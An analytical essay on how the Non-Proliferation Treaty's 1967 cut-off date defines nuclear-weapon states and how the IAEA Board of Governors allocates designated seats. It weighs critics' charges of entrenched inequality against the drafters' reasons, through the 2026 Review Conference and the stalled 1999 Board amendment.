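The words "or other nuclear explosive device" addressed a more technical worry. In American usage, a device was a weapon only if it was designed for use on a carrier such as a bomber or missile. *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1967) records that in January 1967 Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), reminded West German diplomats of an old debate over whether the Soviet Union had exploded a weapon or merely a device in the 1940s. If the definition had mentioned only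 weapons, the same debate could have arisen over any country's first test. The United States had also argued since August 1966 that nobody could develop nuclear explosives for digging canals without learning how to make a bomb. Brazil proposed amendments, including one to the definition, to protect its freedom to make peaceful nuclear explosives. Among the committee's members only India sympathised, and both chairmen rejected them.

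### France and China

The fixed date included France and China as nuclear-weapon states, though neither took part in the negotiations. France had a seat on the Geneva committee but left it empty because President de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise and wanted the five nuclear powers to negotiate directly. China belonged to neither the committee nor the United Nations, and had made clear by September 1963 that it would not subscribe to any non-proliferation agreement. These details come from the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a declassified official history.

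West Germany had insisted that China should adhere. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his American and British counterparts in September 1963 that a treaty would be worthwhile without France or China. ACDA reached the same view about China in May 1964, because China would almost certainly refuse to sign and insisting on its signature would make any agreement impossible. The 1967 draft therefore required ratification by the nuclear-weapon States that had signed, so that one that had not signed could not delay the treaty's entry into force. The final text required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states.

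The treaty gave France and China a privileged status, though neither government wanted the treaty, because the signatories needed to know how to treat them. Article I forbids helping "any non-nuclear-weapon State" to make nuclear weapons, and Article III requires safeguards on nuclear exports to any such state. Both articles apply even to states that have not joined. With a cut-off before 1960, Britain could not lawfully have helped France with its weapons, and exports of uranium to French power stations would have needed IAEA inspection. France and China could also have joined only by promising to make no more nuclear weapons, which both were very unlikely to do.

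The case for including China depends on reading the principle against rewarding tests as a way to influence what governments do next. A critic could say the principle should have excluded at least China, which first tested in October 1964, nearly three years after the General Assembly had unanimously called for a treaty to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. But refusing China the status in 1967 would not have undone its test. It would only have made China less likely to join the treaty later, and the date already denied the status to any country that tested afterward.

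Defining the nuclear-weapon states by an act and a date also classified China without naming it. This was convenient because the United States dealt with Beijing only through the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw. The convenience may have been one reason for the wording, although this is an inference from the circumstances.

In 1968 China called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign. France also stayed out, but said that it would behave "exactly as the States adhering to the Treaty". When China acceded in March 1992 and France in August, the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state already covered them, so neither had to negotiate its terms.

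### Israel and the untested device

The Arms Control Association dates Israel's secret acquisition of the ability to build a nuclear explosive to around 1967, close to the cut-off. Under the American wording of 1966, Israel would have been a nuclear-weapon State if it controlled a nuclear weapon on the chosen day, and only Israel could have known whether it did. It could have kept silent for years and then claimed the status. Requiring an explosion made the question easy to settle. Israel was not known to have tested a nuclear device, so it could join the treaty only by renouncing nuclear weapons.

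The explosion requirement and the cutoff date depend on each other. Without the date, requiring an explosion would have been dangerous, because a state with an untested device could have gained a lawful arsenal by setting it off. Once the date had passed, a test gained such a state nothing under the treaty. Israel could stay silent about its nuclear program and had no legal reason to do otherwise. In June 1968 it voted for the resolution commending the treaty, but it did not join the treaty.

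Shaker noted that a state that had exploded a device in complete secrecy before 1967 would meet the definition, and could have revealed the test later and claimed nuclear-weapon status. One delegate allowed for this in September 1967 by remarking that the definition limited the group to the five powers "known" to have exploded a device. The possibility was remote, and it would shrink with every year in which no state came forward.

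Fisher told the Senate that the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state would exclude any state that built a bomb after the cutoff date. Shaker considered what would happen if such a state wanted to join. It could submit its accession papers to one of the three depositary governments, unless they refused them, but it would then have to stop producing weapons or persuade the parties to amend the definition. Shaker thought this scenario far-fetched, and India, which exploded a device in 1974, had not tried to join this way when he wrote.

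The Americans did recognise one way for a new state to acquire nuclear status. West Germany's ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, said in January 1967 that his government's most important question was whether a united Europe could have nuclear weapons under the treaty. William Foster, ACDA's director, replied in writing that a new federated European state could succeed to the nuclear status of Britain or France if it controlled its own defence and the foreign policy related to it. Succession would be automatic, he wrote, so it would not involve a forbidden transfer. Secretary of State Dean Rusk repeated this to the Senate in 1968. The exception fits the argument against rewarding tests, since a European federation would gain the status by inheriting an existing arsenal, without having to test a weapon.

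### Why 1 January 1967?

The U.S. Department of State's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, sent to American embassies on 24 August 1967, the day the identical drafts appeared, explains that the definition was meant to prevent an increase in the number of nuclear-weapon States. It gives the date as appropriate because in late 1966 the General Assembly had adopted Resolution 2149, which urgently appealed to all states to avoid anything that might encourage proliferation or hamper a treaty. The Soviet Union had its own reason to like this choice. In a 1966 United Nations summary record, its delegate, Roshchin, welcomed the almost unanimous adoption of a Soviet-initiated resolution on refraining from such actions, almost certainly Resolution 2149.

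The explanation is that governments had fair notice, so after the appeal none could complain that it had tested in good faith and then been refused the status. This is reasonable but not very strong, because an appeal to hold off while governments negotiate is not a warning that anyone who ignores it will permanently lose a legal status. The stated purpose also needs qualifying, since the definition can limit the number of nuclear-armed states only indirectly, through the incentives and assurances described above.

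The exact day was arbitrary, but the choice made very little difference. China had become the fifth nuclear power in October 1964, and no other country had tested a weapon by the time the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so any date between the two would have produced the same five states. The drafters recognised the existing nuclear powers by choosing a date that had already passed. A future date would have been much worse, since every government with a weapons programme would have known how long it had left to qualify.

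This defence explains why the line fell in 1967, but not why it should stay there. The argument about rewards only requires closing the nuclear group to new members. The drafters could have refused every later tester and still set a time limit on the privileges of the five, or provided that a state which dismantled its arsenal would lose its special status and accept the same duties as the other parties.

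In 1967 and 1968, the debate over permanence was mostly about how long the whole treaty should last. The United States wanted unlimited duration, arguing that this would inspire confidence and that a review conference and the power to amend would deal with changing conditions. Australia's prime minister was unwilling to give up the nuclear option for as long as twenty-five years when he could not know how his region would develop. The final text provided for a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for further fixed periods. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, leaving the cut-off date unchanged.

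Amendment is a poor substitute for a time limit, because each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block any change to the definition, which favours them. Defenders of the fixed date can answer that the drafters meant the distinction between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states to end through the disarmament talks that Article VI requires. Japan's delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee that the distinction would dissolve only when all states had eliminated their nuclear weapons. On that account, the date will matter until the five, among others, decide to disarm.

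## The case that both rules turned an early lead into lasting rank

Critics of the two rules accept that the drafters had practical problems to solve, but object that the solutions gave the leading nuclear states of the 1950s and 1960s a status that latecomers could rarely reach. They also object that the leading states largely wrote the rules themselves. Some critics base their case on equality, some on timing and some on a promise of disarmament.

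### Equal members, unequal seats

Article IV.C of the IAEA Statute bases the agency on the sovereign equality of its members, but Article VI ranks them by technology. Governments noticed this tension before the agency existed, when India warned of a colonial situation and Denmark of "groups of unequal status". Denmark was objecting to the seats for uranium producers, the last of which disappeared in 1973, but India's warning concerned the Board as a whole.

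Later critics attacked designation itself. In 1988, according to Mayhew, the Philippine delegate told the Board that "differentiation in membership" had no justification in a body open to all states. Since 2015 Iran has complained in the General Conference of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states. In Iran's view this puts the Conference, where every member sits, below a body that most members could never join. "Never" is too strong, since any member of an area group can stand for election. Iran also has its own reasons to want a weaker Board, which has found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. But "self-perpetuating" is fair, since designated members can vote on the next list.

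Elected members, unlike designated ones, have to wait between turns, and the wait depends on the area. In 1977 Pakistan pointed out that the average interval was over nine years in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia, but under six years in the other areas.

Members have also treated sovereign equality as a principle with practical consequences. In 1996 the President of the General Conference read out an agreed statement that the principle required every member to belong to one of the eight areas. In 2023 the Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, for a resolution on restoring sovereign equality, which concerned the states that no area group had admitted. A critic can reasonably argue that if equality suffers when some states cannot stand for election, it also suffers when thirteen others do not need to.

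Defenders can answer that sovereign equality has never required equal representation. The United Nations Charter affirms the same principle and gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council. Every IAEA member has one vote in the General Conference, and in principle any of them could become one of the most advanced. This reading of the Statute is hard to fault, but it is a weaker answer to the Philippine objection that the distinction lacked a justification, whether or not it was lawful.

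A more substantial reply is that the Agency needs an effective executive. When the General Conference asked for a review of the Board's composition in 1968, it listed the Board's effectiveness among the things to preserve. During talks in 1986 and 1987, the United States circulated a paper arguing that a 44-member Board would find consensus harder to reach, put more pressure on its chair and cost more, and that it might drift from executive work into legislation at the Conference's expense. These are good reasons for a small Board, but a Board of 35 elected members would be no larger than the present one. A defense of designation has to show why the same states should always be present, and Italy's argument about continuous participation is much more useful for that purpose.

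In reply to Iran, the United States defended the 1999 amendment as the proper way to change the Board. The amendment would keep the higher rank of designated members but open it to more states, raising the number of designated seats from 13 to 18. It would also raise the number of elected seats from 22 to 25.

### Too late to qualify

Many of the states that now rank below the leaders were not yet independent when the drafters chose the tests. In 1969 Ghana explained that the Statute had originally put Africa and the Middle East into one area because Africa had been "all but non-existent" to the rest of the world until about 1957, the year Ghana became independent. A colony had no nuclear programme of its own to assess. Miners in the Belgian Congo dug much of the early uranium, but Belgium held the claim to a producer's seat.

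African states also had trouble winning the seats that did not depend on technology. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment reserving three elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, but elected nobody from that area at the same session, although an African candidate was standing. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". Britain then proposed that two African states attend the Board without a vote, which some governors called "second-class membership". Ghana and Tunisia took up these places in 1962, after the Conference again failed to elect an African country. The designated seat for the area belonged to South Africa, whose government denied most of its people the vote.

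Under the Statute, at least, a late arrival can catch up, but critics suspected that the standard would change as they came closer to meeting it. In 1977, when African and Asian members asked for more elected seats, the United States argued that technical advancement and financial contributions should count alongside geography. Bangladesh said that the Americans had discovered a definition of equitable geographical distribution that relied on "abundance of technical knowledge". Niger said it would be absurd if the areas containing the principal uranium producers could not make themselves heard. Uranium production had helped South Africa win its seat twenty years earlier, so Niger had a good point.

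The NPT's cut-off date prevents states that tested later from gaining recognised nuclear status. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* summarises India's complaint that the treaty stops horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to more states, while accepting vertical proliferation, the growth of arsenals in states that already have them. India called this discriminatory and stayed out. It also objected that the date penalised restraint. India had a substantial civil nuclear programme in the mid-1960s but had not built a bomb. If it had exploded a device in 1966, the treaty would have recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state. Because it waited until 1974, the definition treated it in the same way as a state that had never had a reactor.

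The best-known statement of the case is "Against Nuclear Apartheid", which Jaswant Singh published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1998, a few months after India had tested weapons again. Singh was then an adviser to India's prime minister and soon became foreign minister. He argued that if nuclear deterrence worked for the five powers and their allies, there was no good reason why it should not work for India. He thought a consistent policy would mean either global disarmament or equal and legitimate security for all. The comparison with apartheid is apt in one respect, because the treaty assigns each state to a class that it can do nothing to change.

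The comparison is weak in other respects. Black South Africans could not opt out of apartheid, whereas India could decline to join the NPT and did. The cut-off also does not separate rich countries from poor ones, or former empires from former colonies. China was poor in 1964 and qualified, while West Germany, Japan, Italy, Sweden and Canada were rich and did not. The timing argument, as a claim about late industrialisation, therefore explains the IAEA's list better than the NPT's. It is stronger for countries that were still colonies or had just become independent, because they had no real opportunity to qualify under either rule. Few of them have shown any wish for a bomb, however, so most have lost standing rather than a weapon they wanted.

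Singh's second option would let every state seek the security that the five enjoy. That includes India's neighbours, and Pakistan tested its own weapons within weeks of India in 1998. An equal right to nuclear weapons would probably leave many states less safe than an unequal ban. Singh's first option, disarmament for everyone, avoids this problem, and member states that criticise the treaty have also asked for it.

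### How disarmament came into the treaty

Many governments could accept the NPT's inequality as temporary, and they read Article VI as the promise that it would be. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 had no such article and dealt with disarmament only in the preamble, as an intention. In September Mexico proposed a binding duty that applied only to the nuclear-weapon States and listed what they had to negotiate, including an end to nuclear tests and the manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the elimination of existing stockpiles.

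The two chairmen put an article on disarmament into their next draft, in January 1968, but extended the duty to all parties and replaced Mexico's list with "effective measures". In March they added the words "at an early date", which Sweden had requested. *THE NPT AT 50* (Kimball, 2018) reproduces the final wording. It requires each party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race, on nuclear disarmament and on a treaty for general disarmament. The duty is therefore vaguer than the one Mexico wanted, and a nuclear-weapon State can point out that every other party shares it.

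Governments disagree about whether the non-nuclear-weapon States accepted the treaty in exchange for Article VI or whether the article merely accompanied it. Timerbaev (1999), a Soviet diplomat who had worked on non-proliferation since the 1950s, writes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that these States would have refused to renounce the bomb without the article's disarmament pledge. This is fairly strong testimony because he was an official of a nuclear power. But the drafting record also shows other motives, above all the wish to bind rivals, and no clause makes the ban on acquiring weapons conditional on progress towards disarmament.

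In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The opinion is not binding, but it supports the critics' reading and contradicts NTI's view that the parties need only pursue the negotiations.

The parties review the treaty about every five years, and complaints about Article VI date from the first conference, in 1975. *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the treaty, covers the first five conferences. In 1975 the parties recorded their serious concern that the arms race had "continued unabated". The Soviet Union and the United States replied that their first agreements on strategic arms were considerable progress. In 1980 and 1990 the parties could not agree on a final declaration, mainly because of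 Article VI. By 1995 the nuclear-weapon States were saying that the arms race was over.

Cuts in warhead numbers give that defence some support. Timerbaev cites an estimate of 60,000 to 80,000 American and Soviet warheads at the height of the Cold War. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12,241 in all nine nuclear-armed states in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Even on the lower estimate, the total has fallen by about four-fifths. Critics can answer that Moscow and Washington made these cuts between themselves as their rivalry eased, and that both still have nuclear arsenals. Both points are true, but anyone who calls Article VI a dead letter still has to explain a reduction of this size.

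### The 1995 extension

The obvious reply to all three arguments is that states accepted these terms. The General Assembly endorsed the NPT in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and no government had to sign it. IAEA members also knew how the Board worked when they joined. In 1995, the NPT's parties could have limited the inequality by extending the treaty for a fixed period, which would have given the non-nuclear-weapon States a date at which to demand results.

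According to Reaching Critical Will, an overwhelming majority of parties strongly supported indefinite extension, while several non-aligned states offered alternatives. South Africa proposed extending the treaty indefinitely, with principles for measuring its implementation and a stronger review process. The parties agreed on much the same combination. The government that had replaced apartheid a year earlier therefore helped make the treaty permanent, which fits badly with describing the treaty as nuclear apartheid.

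Consent is a weaker reply for the IAEA than for the NPT. A country that wanted the agency's help with medicine or power reactors had to accept the whole Statute, and most of today's members joined after the formula was in place. Their decision to join is therefore weak evidence of whether they thought the terms fair.

Even in 1995, the consent was politically conditional. Timerbaev notes that the parties extended the NPT only after the nuclear-weapon States had reaffirmed their commitment to eliminating their arsenals. Most non-nuclear-weapon States also wanted negotiations on elimination "within a time-bound framework". They got no timetable, but they did get wide support for finishing by 1996 a treaty that would ban all nuclear tests. The treaty opened for signature on schedule in September 1996 but has still not entered into force.

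Indefinite extension also deprived the non-nuclear-weapon States of their best bargaining position, because they could no longer make the treaty's renewal depend on disarmament. They still had the review conferences, which usually work by consensus, so any party can block an agreed result. The conferences seemed to work at first. In 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and in 2010 the parties agreed on a 64-point action plan. The 2015 conference failed to reach agreement, and two years later 122 states voted for a separate treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which none of the five has joined.

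### After the 2026 Review Conference

The most recent review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without an agreed outcome. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972 (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Is the non proliferation treaty heading toward its twilight years*).

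The immediate cause of the failure was a dispute over Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked on 28 February. The last draft contained a bracketed statement that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing unnamed diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not submit the text for adoption.

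This collapse was not a direct judgment on the disarmament bargain. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 it was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also names Iran as the main cause of the latest failure, but suggests that another dispute might have made the conference fail anyway.

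The successive drafts are better evidence for the critics. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon States, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove commitments to specific steps that would reduce the number and importance of their weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the last. Negotiators removed or weakened several points, including the urgency of disarmament, criticism of arsenal modernisation, a successor to New START, and the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. The last change matters most here, because that principle directly contradicts the view that the treaty made the five States' rank permanent.

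The five also disagree about who should move first. The United States called for arms-control talks among all five, and China replied that the United States had the largest arsenal and was trying to shift its responsibility onto others. Iran accused the United States, Britain, France and the allies under their protection of a "manifest violation" of their obligations, but did not accuse Russia or China. A modest step towards accountability also failed when Russia and China objected to a US proposal to save the paragraphs on a stronger review process as a separate decision. The draft would also have had the parties discuss the nuclear-weapon States' own reports at the next conference, in 2031.

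BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* interprets the third failure as a sign that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate, though they were meant to support one another. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, similarly told the nuclear-weapon States that it was wrong to assume they could neglect their own commitments while others kept theirs on non-proliferation. She also stressed that the legal obligations remained in force. The evidence supports both points, since progress under Article VI has stalled and the ban on new nuclear-weapon States still binds those who accepted it.

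Non-nuclear-weapon States also gain security from one another's promises. BASIC says the treaty rests partly on this collective security, together with an assurance that the nuclear-armed states are pursuing disarmament. If that is right, the lack of progress on disarmament under Article VI weakens this security too. But a country worried mainly about its neighbours may still value their promises more than cuts to American or Russian stockpiles. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and related arrangements with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Nobody can verify that number, and alliances and cost must also have restrained some governments, but the treaty's contribution to security is probably large.

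The security argument justifies the ban much better than it justifies a permanent exception for five states, since a deadline for ending the exception would not have weakened the protection the ban provides. Defenders can reply that no treaty with a deadline was on offer. That is very likely correct, since the superpowers had declined to accept even Mexico's list of subjects to negotiate.

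## Did the designated seats on the Board change hands?

If the IAEA's ranking rule works as written, states that advance should displace states that fall behind, but if the critics are right, the early leaders should still hold their seats. The outgoing Board reports its designations to the General Conference every year, so anyone can compare the names across decades. In the table below, the lists for 1957, 1963 and 1973 come from Mayhew, and the latest comes from the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025).

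| Area | 1957 | 1963 | 1973 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | Canada, United States | Canada, United States | Canada, United States |
| Latin America | Brazil | Argentina | Brazil | Brazil |
| Western Europe | France, United Kingdom | France, United Kingdom | France, Italy, United Kingdom, West Germany | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom |
| Eastern Europe | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | Russia |
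| Africa | South Africa | South Africa | South Africa | South Africa |
| South Asia | India | India | India | India |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Australia | Australia | Australia |
| Far East | Japan | Japan | Japan | China, Japan |
| Seats held by turns | Czechoslovakia, Portugal, Sweden | Czechoslovakia, Norway, Portugal | None | None |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 12 | 13 |

The Statute grouped the Middle East with Africa until 1973 and has grouped it with South Asia since. The seats that rotated were those for uranium producers and a supplier of technical assistance.

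Leaving those three seats aside, nine of the ten designated members of 1957 still held designated seats in 1963. The tenth, Brazil, was back by 1973, when all ten were among the twelve designated members. All of those twelve except Italy held designated seats in 2025–26. The designated members in 2025–26 were the original ten plus Germany, China and the Netherlands.

This supports much of the critics' charge, though a stable list is not in itself evidence of unfairness. A fair yearly test would produce the same list if the same countries stayed ahead, and the United States, Russia and France would be on almost anyone's list. The way the changes happened is better evidence, particularly whether a newcomer ever took the seat of a state it had overtaken.

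### Two shared seats

Brazil and Argentina have alternated in the Latin American seat. Brazil held it in 1957 and 1973 and Argentina in 1963, and in each of those years the other country sat on the Board as an elected member. Both were also members in 2021–22, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Eleven countries newly elected to IAEA board* (2021), and in 2025–26, according to the IAEA.

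In September 2026 Brazil won an elected seat for 2026–28, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026). A state cannot hold two seats, and the Statute's formula always produces at least one designated member from Latin America. Another Latin American country, almost certainly Argentina, must therefore hold the designated seat for 2026–27.

The exchange avoids the ban on re-election because nothing in Article VI stops an elected member from moving to a designated seat. Brazil held the designated seat for two years from 2024, then moved to an elected seat for two years. If Argentina does the reverse, both countries can stay on the Board indefinitely. The arrangement also avoids a yearly dispute over which of two fairly similar nuclear programmes is more advanced. For the rest of Latin America, it is worse than having one permanent member, because the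 pair occupy both the designated seat and one of the area's five elected seats.

Western Europe has a similar arrangement. IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024) lists thirteen designated members for 2024–25, and the only change the following year was that the Netherlands replaced Belgium. Belgium still kept a place on the Board, because the General Conference elected it in September 2025.

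Western Europe has four designated members, and an area can have more than one only if all of them are among the world's ten most advanced in nuclear technology. The Board designated Belgium in June 2024 and replaced it with the Netherlands a year later, so it counted first one and then the other among the ten. Neither country's nuclear industry can have changed enough in a year to explain the switch, so they were very probably taking turns. South Korea, which builds and exports power reactors, joined the Board in 2021 by election rather than designation, as it had in 1957.

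### From five places to nine

The first enlargement of the Board did not affect the designated seats. According to a South African delegate, the drafters of the Statute informally understood that one of the three elected seats not tied to an area would go to Africa and the Middle East. Some governments denied being committed to this. In 1957 the General Conference elected Egypt from that area but not Morocco, and resentment over this led the Conference to ask for an amendment in 1960.

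South Africa proposed two more elected seats, which would not have affected its own designated seat. Argentina instead proposed two more designated seats, one for Africa and the Middle East and one for Latin America. This would have let both Argentina and Brazil hold designated seats, but it got little support and Argentina withdrew it. The Soviet Union wanted to divide the whole Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, which would have given political alignment more weight than technology, but it never formally proposed this.

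The Board settled on a text from Iraq and Mexico that added two elected seats. Canada supported it "without enthusiasm", and only Argentina opposed it. The amendment, adopted in 1961, took effect on 31 January 1963 and left the designated members with a majority of one, 13 seats out of 25.

The NPT then gave governments a reason to reopen the question, because it would greatly expand the agency's inspections. In August and September 1968, a United Nations conference of non-nuclear-weapon States assumed that the agency would review the Board's composition "in the light of its new responsibilities" and recommended broader geographical representation and more views from developing countries. The IAEA's General Conference asked the Board for a review the same year.

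A committee of the whole Board took up the review in 1969 and had eight competing proposals by February 1970. Mexico wanted 20 designated seats, five for the most advanced states and three for each of five regional groupings. The United Arab Republic (now Egypt) wanted four seats for the nuclear-weapon States other than China and 27 for everyone else. A revised version of Italy's plan, with 27 co-sponsors, gained the most support. It raised the number of "most advanced" members from five to nine and the number of elected seats from 12 to 22, and it abolished the seats that states took turns holding.

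The Soviet Union backed a Board of 31, with ten designated members chosen by the old formula. It argued that a smaller Board would give developing countries proportionately more weight. The gain would have been slight, since designated members would have held 32 per cent of the seats under the Soviet plan and 35 per cent under its rival. Its allies objected mainly to the distribution of the permanent seats. Czechoslovakia complained that the Italian formula gave "undue weight to Western Europe" in these seats, and at the General Conference Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia tried to cut their number from nine to seven. Czechoslovakia also stood to lose its turns in a designated seat, which no doubt strengthened its objection.

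Twenty of the Board's 25 members had already spoken in favor of the Italian formula. The Conference adopted it in 1970 by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions, and it took effect on 1 June 1973.

The amendment added four places for the most advanced states but brought in only two newcomers, West Germany and Italy. Japan and India had already held seats as leaders of their own areas. Under the new formula they probably counted among the nine most advanced, together with the two North American states, the Soviet Union and four Western European states. Brazil, South Africa and Australia held seats as area leaders, for a total of twelve. West Germany and Italy could not have entered as area leaders, because Britain and France already represented Western Europe, so they needed the longer list of the most advanced.

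The NPT gave both countries a strong reason to want these seats. Each had a growing nuclear industry that the treaty would open to inspection, and the Board would judge the inspection agreements and reports. Mayhew's account does not describe the two countries joining the treaty in return for seats, but they ratified it only in 1975, two years after the seats became available. The Soviet Union, by contrast, predicted that upsetting the Board's political balance would discourage governments from joining.

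Six of the seven countries at the top of the US Senate's 1968 list of possible bomb-makers had designated seats in 1973: Australia, Canada, India, Italy, Japan and West Germany. Sweden, the seventh, had an elected seat. A government that wanted the treaty to succeed might well have been content with this, since the states most able to build weapons would be present whenever the Board discussed inspections.

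The amendment also ended the designated members' majority, leaving them with 12 of the 34 seats. Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal lost the only designated seats they could expect to hold. Of the four, only Czechoslovakia joined the new Board, by election.

### South Africa and Egypt

The comparison of four years leaves out the only time the Board took a designated seat away from one of the original ten. In 1977 it designated Egypt instead of South Africa as the most advanced member in Africa.

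South Africa lost its designated seat because of objections to apartheid, not because of its level of technology. It was still one of the world's main uranium producers and had been running a research reactor for more than a decade, and there is no sign that Egypt had overtaken it. African states had kept South Africa out of their area group, and in 1996 Morocco's ambassador told the General Conference that the group had welcomed it back once apartheid ended. South Africa also recovered its designated seat after apartheid and still holds it in the latest lists.

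The voting balance probably mattered too. Until 1973, designated members held a majority and could have protected one another by voting together. By 1977, elected members outnumbered them 22 to 12. Africa had also become a separate area under the Statute, so any replacement for South Africa had to be another African state.

South Africa's loss of its designated seat counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim. It is also awkward for defenders of the technological advancement test, because the Board went against the test to remove South Africa. South Africa returned through the same kind of judgement after its government changed.

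The Board has not treated Russia as it treated South Africa. In its protest of June 2026, the European Union argued that designated members, even more than others, must meet the obligations of the Statute (EEAS 2026), but Russia kept its seat. Removing Russia would not have left Eastern Europe without a designated member, because the formula would have given the seat to the next most advanced state in the area. The reason for the difference is more likely political, since South Africa was isolated in its own region, while Russia has allies on the Board and a nuclear industry whose cooperation the agency still needs.

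### A tenth place for China

The People's Republic of China joined the IAEA in 1984. The "China" that won an elected seat in 1963 was the government in Taipei. Beijing had exploded its first nuclear device in 1964 but had no operating nuclear power station until 1991. Its claim to be among the most advanced nuclear states therefore rested largely on its military programme, which the Statute's wording allows the Board to count.

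If the number of places had stayed at nine, China's arrival would have displaced the lowest-ranked state. If that was India, it could have returned as the leader of the Middle East and South Asia, whereas Italy would have lost its seat because Western Europe already had other members among the nine. An amendment removed this risk by raising the number to ten.

The Board recommended this amendment "unanimously and even without any discussion", and the General Conference adopted it in 1984. It took effect on 28 December 1989, but China had held a designated seat since 1984. The old formula could have allowed this. With China among the nine and India as an area leader, it would already have produced thirteen designated members, as the ten-place formula does today.

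West Germany, Italy and China all gained their seats through an enlargement of the list, without displacing anyone. A state outside the list has therefore needed the existing members to agree to add a seat, as well as needing to catch up with them. China had an obvious claim that nobody wished to dispute. A country that had only caught up with Italy or Belgium would have had much more trouble persuading the Board to amend the Statute for it.

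### Twenty-two years over the elected seats

Delegates noticed how easily China had been accommodated, because by 1984 they had failed for seven years to agree on the elected seats. The dispute began when Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. They argued mainly that these regions were underrepresented. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23 per cent, but 15 per cent of the Board. The Middle East and South Asia had 16 members, or 15 per cent, but 10 per cent of the Board.

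Britain doubted that a larger Board would work efficiently. Other governments feared that concessions to two areas would bring claims from all the rest. In 1978 the sponsors reduced their request to one extra seat for each area, but the Board still could not agree. The General Conference asked for "further consideration" and repeated the request in nearly the same words for years. Senegal remarked that the discussion had produced "such a wealth of sophisms". By 1981 the United States, Canada and several others were saying plainly that the Board, already among the largest of its kind in the United Nations system, did not need to grow.

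After the amendment for China, Pakistan warned that refusing a modest increase would lead to demands for a much bigger one. Canada questioned whether it was proper to reopen the matter of elected seats so soon after the Board had agreed to a new designated seat. This was a poor argument, because the elected seats had been on the agenda long before China joined.

The difference in treatment also has less cynical explanations. China's seat concerned one state and affected the others very little. An extra seat for Africa would have permanently changed the proportions between areas, so every area had an interest in the result. Belgium said openly in 1985 that no reform had any chance unless it preserved the "blocking third", meaning enough votes for one side to stop a decision that requires a two-thirds majority, such as the budget. The industrial countries could accept one more designated member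 without much danger to that third, but a large increase in elected members might have removed it.

Middle-sized European countries wanted more designated seats. Spain proposed a Board of 44 with 20 designated members, and Italy, with Belgium, Spain and Sweden, proposed 17 on a Board of the same size. Both plans gave seven designated seats to Western Europe. Argentina suggested a Board of 38 with 15 designated seats. Countries that had advanced since 1957 wanted the same status as the early leaders, while most African and Asian members wanted more of the seats that did not depend on technology. The Soviet Union saw no sufficient reason for Spain's plan, and many developing countries thought their own demand should come first.

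Two working groups met fifteen times between 1986 and 1988. The only concrete result was that the Board opened its committees on technical assistance and on administration and budget to member states that did not sit on the Board.

In 1997 the Board's chairman tried to settle everything in one package. Canada's part of it would have abolished the separate category for the world's most advanced members. The Board would have gained four designated seats and two elected ones, for a total of 41. Non-binding guidelines would have governed future designations, and a list would have assigned every member state to an area. The African members and Morocco each responded with a proposal, and the General Conference welcomed all three without choosing one. The 1999 agreement grew out of a Japanese text.

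### The 1999 amendment

The amendment would add five designated seats and three elected ones, bringing the Board to 43. Like the earlier enlargements, it would make room for new members without requiring any to leave. It cannot take effect until it meets two conditions.

Two-thirds of the agency's members must accept the amendment, as with any other, so the number required rises as states join. It was 96 in 2007 and 120 in 2025. By July 2025 only 68 states had accepted the amendment, eight more than in 2017. At that rate of one a year, reaching 120 would take more than 50 years even if no other state joined. Membership has since reached 182, according to allAfrica (2026), which raises the requirement to 122.

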